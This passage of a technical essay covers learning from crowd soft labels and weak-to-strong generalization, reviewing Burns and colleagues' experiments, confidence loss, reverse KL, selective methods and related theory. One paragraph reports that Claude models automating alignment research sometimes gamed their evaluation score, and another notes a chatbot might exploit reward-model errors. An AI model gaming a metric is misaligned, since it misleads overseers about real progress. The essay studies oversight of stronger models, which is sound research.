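When the task is a matter of opinion, there is little reason to use hard labels. Even on tasks with correct answers, Singh and colleagues found that training on soft labels alone matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on hard labels. If the hard labels are better than the crowd's and the model already beats the crowd's plurality answer, a λ of about 0.3 is a cautious start and 0.5 is a sensible upper limit. These values come from the threshold, not from experiments. The limit should apply to each kind of item, so a soft-labelled set full of difficult examples needs a lower overall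 λ.

Sucholutsky and colleagues similarly suggest, as a rule of thumb, using softer labels when data are scarce and harder ones when data are plentiful. They also found that labels can be too soft. Their participants rated how well each of ten classes fitted a photograph. Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs was 0.76 when the training labels kept all ten classes, and 0.46 when the labels for most photographs kept only the top two.

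A large soft-labelled set can go into every batch from the start. Doing this with a small set would repeat the same examples thousands of times, as in the 2017 baseline. For a small set, training on the hard labels first is safer, followed by a short final phase at a low learning rate with both kinds of label in each batch. If each item has only a few annotators, the results in *Same Target, Different Basins* favour training on one annotator's answer at a time instead of on the proportion who chose each answer.

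During that phase, accuracy and human-likeness should be measured separately. Human-likeness is best measured against annotators whose labels were not used in training, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* does in one of its tests. Deciding when to stop by soft-label loss alone is risky, because that loss can keep falling while the model learns the crowd's mistakes.

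Overall scores can also hide a trade-off. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, found no clear change in overall F1 from training on disagreement in any of 16 comparisons. However, soft labels improved the match with annotators on contested comments and worsened it on unanimous ones. The models marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. Results for unanimous and contested items, and for each class, should therefore be reported separately.

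The pattern of changes helps to identify the cause. A pull towards the crowd should lower accuracy only on the $b$ items. Losses on items that the model and the plurality both got right suggest forgetting or overfitting.

| Sign on held-out items | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses more $b$ items than it gains $c$ items | It is learning shared errors | Lower λ, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
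| It loses items that it and the plurality both got right | Forgetting or overfitting | Use fewer steps, a lower learning rate or more hard-labelled examples |
| KL divergence improves but entropy correlation does not | It is less confident everywhere, not just on disputed items | Collect more annotators per item before raising λ |
| The match improves on disputed items but worsens on unanimous ones | Disputed items have too much influence | Add unanimous items to the soft-labelled set, or lower λ |
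| Accuracy falls sharply in one class | The two sets use different conventions or class proportions | Check the labels and rebalance the sets |

The model will lose some of the $b$ items, because they were chosen as items the original model got right and any further training will change a few answers. A control run of the same length on hard labels shows how many losses to expect. A small drop in accuracy could also be due to chance. If the model loses 20 of the 90 $b$ items in the earlier sample of 1,000 and gains 10 of the 40 $c$ items, its accuracy falls by one point, but 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time. Anyone who uses these items to choose λ or a stopping point also needs a fresh sample to measure the final model, since the chosen settings will partly fit chance features of the first sample.

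## Options when no labels are better than the crowd's

Better hard labels can stop a model from learning the crowd's mistakes, but they aren't always available. If the model already does the task more accurately than the plurality label, it may be safest not to train it on the crowd's labels. But a language model that has only been pretrained, or trained to predict large amounts of text, may know enough to outperform the crowd and still need labels to learn which task to do. When a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization.

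### A small model in the labellers' place

The term comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels for half of a dataset, then had it label the other half. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

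On language tasks, the small model's labels were soft labels taken from its output probabilities, as in knowledge distillation.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 90%, the student 93% and the ceiling is 95%, the student has recovered three of the five points, or 60%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

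A positive PGR does not show that the training helped, because the formula leaves out the larger model's accuracy beforehand. If the model had already scored 94%, the same training would have lowered its accuracy by a point and still given a PGR of 60%. Something similar happened when Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles. The larger models' pretraining data included many games, and some models solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on a much weaker model's answers than they had without any fine-tuning. Lalor, Wu and Yu warned about this kind of loss in 2017, though here the labels came from a model instead of a crowd.

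### Results of plain fine-tuning

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language datasets converted to two-class tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to 0% of the gap with the smallest supervisors and sometimes more than 40% when they were only a little larger than their supervisors.

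The worst results came from reward modelling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A reward model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

The students' improvement on their supervisors is surprising, because a student that fit its supervisor's labels perfectly would reproduce the errors in them, just as a model that perfectly fit a crowd's labels would. Its PGR would be zero, so any gain depends on the student not fitting its labels perfectly.

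When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels raised it by only about five points. It is therefore hard to know when to stop without correct labels.

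The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement than that, which is possible only if student and supervisor made some of the same mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

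Training on flawed labels can prepare a model to learn from a few correct ones. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the supervisor's labels and then trained only a new final layer on correct labels. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% when they skipped the first step and 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model on correct labels. A final layer has far fewer parameters than a whole model, so training one may be a good use of a small set of correct labels.

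### Training the student partly on its own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added what they called an auxiliary confidence loss. It makes the student's own answer part of its training target:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = H(t,q), \qquad t = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{q}.$$

Here $q$ is the student's output, $w$ is the supervisor's soft label, and $\hat{q}$ is the student's output turned into a hard label. The cut-off between the two classes is adjusted for each training batch so that half the examples fall on each side, which suits these tasks because their classes were about equal in size. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

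This is the same weighted average as in training on hard and soft labels together, with a soft-label weight λ of 1 − α. The student's own answer takes the place of the hard-labelled set in the 2017 remedy. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the student favours the right one. In plain fine-tuning, the target for the right answer is 0.1. With α at 0.75, it is

$$0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.775,$$

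so the student can keep its answer.

But the student's answers, unlike an expert's labels, add no outside information. If the student is wrong and the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the target for the right answer is only 0.225, and training reinforces the student's mistake. The method should therefore help only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree. Starting with α at zero lets the student learn the task before its own answers affect the target.

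With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing how often the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had been trained on.

The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when the student and supervisor were close in strength, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Its balancing step requires that the task have few classes and that there be a good estimate of how common each class is.

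Other methods worked better on the other tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a series of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. They found no method that worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

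### Reversing the KL divergence

A student can also become less sensitive to its supervisor's doubts through a change in the loss. Ordinary soft-label training minimizes $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the supervisor's label and $q$ the student's output. This forward divergence heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to a class that the supervisor thought possible. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, propose the reverse divergence,

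$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which lets the student concentrate on the supervisor's most confident answers. They argue that a weak supervisor's smaller probabilities are often noise, so matching them does more harm than good.

The reverse divergence does not change the end point for an ideal student, because both divergences are zero only when $q = p$. It changes how strongly training pulls the student along the way. With two classes, the gradients on the difference between the two logits are

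$$\text{forward: } q - p, \qquad \text{reverse: } q(1-q)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are now the probabilities of one of the classes. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. The forward gradient is 0.69 and the reverse gradient only 0.05. If the student's probability is 0.6, both are about 0.30. The reverse divergence thus lets a confident student go on disagreeing for longer, whether it is right or wrong.

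Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, $-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$. This is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's top class, so it has the same optimum as training on hard labels. They report that students trained with the reverse losses outperformed those trained with the ordinary ones in most settings.

They also prove a guarantee for the reverse divergence. If $f$ gives the true probabilities, $w$ the supervisor's and $s$ the trained student's, then on average over the inputs

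$$D_{KL}(f\,\|\,s) \le D_{KL}(f\,\|\,w) - D_{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which they still disagree. The proof assumes that the student could represent the true answer exactly, and that averaging any two functions it can learn gives another function it can learn. Either assumption may fail for a real network. A second result is that a student cannot improve much on its supervisor without disagreeing with it, yet it is trained to reduce that disagreement.

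### Using weak labels only where they are needed

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) have a student learn from a weak supervisor's labels on only some questions. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

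The table compares the PGR of this method with that of three others. The student was always the language model Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that require common sense.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective |
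|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

The confidence loss helped much less here than in its best case in 2023. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student scored 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. Reverse KL beat plain fine-tuning in every row, though sometimes only slightly.

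The selective method did best throughout, but it had the advantage of using questions with correct answers from other datasets. The student needed these to learn which questions it could answer correctly. The choice of dataset made little difference. On SciQ with the stronger supervisor, accuracy was between 89.8% and 90.7% with each of three such datasets, compared with 88.1% for plain fine-tuning. The method may therefore suit someone who has correct labels for a related task but not for their own. But it recovered less than half the gap in four of the six rows.

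A 2026 experiment in which AI systems did the research produced a much higher figure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude models then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

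This does not solve the problem, because the Claude models could score each attempt on an evaluation server. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which are missing when no labels are better than the crowd's. In a technical post, Anthropic reports that the models sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways, and warns about overfitting to the metric. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gains vanished in production.

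### When a student can surpass its supervisor

Recent theory explains why results vary so much between tasks. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a simple linear student and measure error by squared distance from the correct answer. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its improvement over the supervisor is

$$\text{gain} = (\text{error filtered out}) - (\text{error the student would make with correct labels}).$$

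A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine whether training on weak labels will help. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different correct answers. In one, a student's error is higher than its supervisor's (4.25 against 3.25), so the training does harm. In the other, the student's error is lower (8.25 against 11.25), so the training helps. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels, but a small number can be enough, which is another reason to obtain a small reference set.

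*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows, but only if the supervisor was not optimally tuned. If such a supervisor's error comes mainly from variance (error that changes from one training sample to the next), a suitably tuned student can always achieve the faster rate. If it comes mainly from bias (error that stays the same across samples), the student can do so only in some settings. The distinction between variance and bias resembles the one between individual and shared errors in a crowd's labels.

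Other results differ on how large the improvement can be and what it requires. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that under some conditions the student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would reduce the student's a hundredfold, ignoring constants. Under other conditions, the student does not improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student no more powerful than its supervisor. If the student has too few examples to copy the supervisor exactly, it may keep more of the supervisor's signal than its noise, or the reverse, depending on the number of examples.

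These results concern simple models, but *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an analysis of pretrained ones. It proves that, if pretraining gives the student a good enough start, the student's performance improves and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias. More weak labels would not raise it further.

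### Whether small models make mistakes like people's

The experiments with small supervisors are good evidence about human labels only if small models make mistakes similar to people's, and Burns and colleagues doubt that they do. Their student models were pretrained on human writing, not on the output of small models, so a small model's mistakes may have been hard for them to predict. Human mistakes may be much easier for a large language model to copy, because its training text contains a great deal about what people believe, including their misconceptions. The chess network Maia also suggests that human mistakes are easier to copy, since it can often predict human blunders from the position.

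Burns and colleagues varied the kind of errors a supervisor made while keeping its accuracy the same. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity using the supervisor's labels. The classifiers barely improved on the supervisor when they could reproduce its errors perfectly, but became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random. With both kinds of error in the labels, the classifiers removed most of the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

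They also made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by stating them in a sentence added to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. People's errors are presumably harder to predict than answers stated in the question, but easier to predict than random noise. Results from small supervisors may therefore be too optimistic for tasks on which people share misconceptions.

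Pretraining may also have made the language tasks too easy, because a model could have read similar questions with correct answers. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues used image models pretrained on unlabeled photographs. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. A student trained on its labels scored 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap. Students can therefore surpass their supervisors without having seen the answers in pretraining, though these labels came from a network, not people.

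*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared a model's own labels with real human labels. In its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, a pretrained model generates labels that fit together and is then fine-tuned on them without outside supervision. The tasks were checking answers to mathematics problems, judging whether statements are true, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowd workers' labels. The advantage over human labels was larger on tasks where language models were already far better than people.

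This is the most direct evidence that training on human labels can hold a strong model back, so one simple option is to leave the crowd's labels out. But mistakes can fit together as well as correct answers do, so coherence alone cannot reveal a misconception that the model has learned from human writing. A chatbot trained with the method matched one trained on high-quality human labels on average, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

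### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human judgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" on what a system can learn. They criticise having people rate a system's actions before anyone has seen the consequences. If the raters do not recognise that an unfamiliar strategy is better, the system gets no reward for finding it.

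Their historical example applies to labels as well as ratings. A system trained to match experts 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and one trained 1,000 years ago in theistic terms. More answers from the same experts would not have corrected either system, since progress required people to test their ideas against the world.

Weak-to-strong experiments counter part of this argument. Most students surpassed their supervisors, so the labeller's own accuracy is not a strict ceiling. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only has to bring out abilities the student already has, not teach it the task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that this can work even when training leaves the student's internal representations unchanged, which supports that suggestion.

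But students did worst at reward modelling, where Silver and Sutton's argument applies most directly because reward models learn from human ratings. There, students recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot against these reward models, and such a chatbot might have exploited the models' remaining errors. Like Silver and Sutton, Burns and colleagues conclude that plain training on human judgements will probably not be enough for systems much more capable than people.

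The two positions are compatible. Weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model has and its labellers lack, so the model can become more accurate than its labellers, but the labels cannot bring out a strategy that neither has. To find new strategies, Silver and Sutton recommend grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of a system's actions. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

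People can also supply grounded rewards, as long as they report what happened to them instead of predicting it. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe with someone who has eaten the cake. The study of knee X-rays applied the same idea by training a network on patients' reports of pain. An annotation project that cannot find better labellers may still be able to get better labels by asking people who have experienced the outcome what happened to them.

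Many labelling tasks have no such outcome, and where one can be measured, it may not capture what people want. For example, a health assistant rewarded only for lowering resting heart rate could give bad advice about everything else. Silver and Sutton suggest using users' feedback to choose which outcomes to reward and to correct that choice over time. Human judgement would then guide the system's goals without defining the correct answers.
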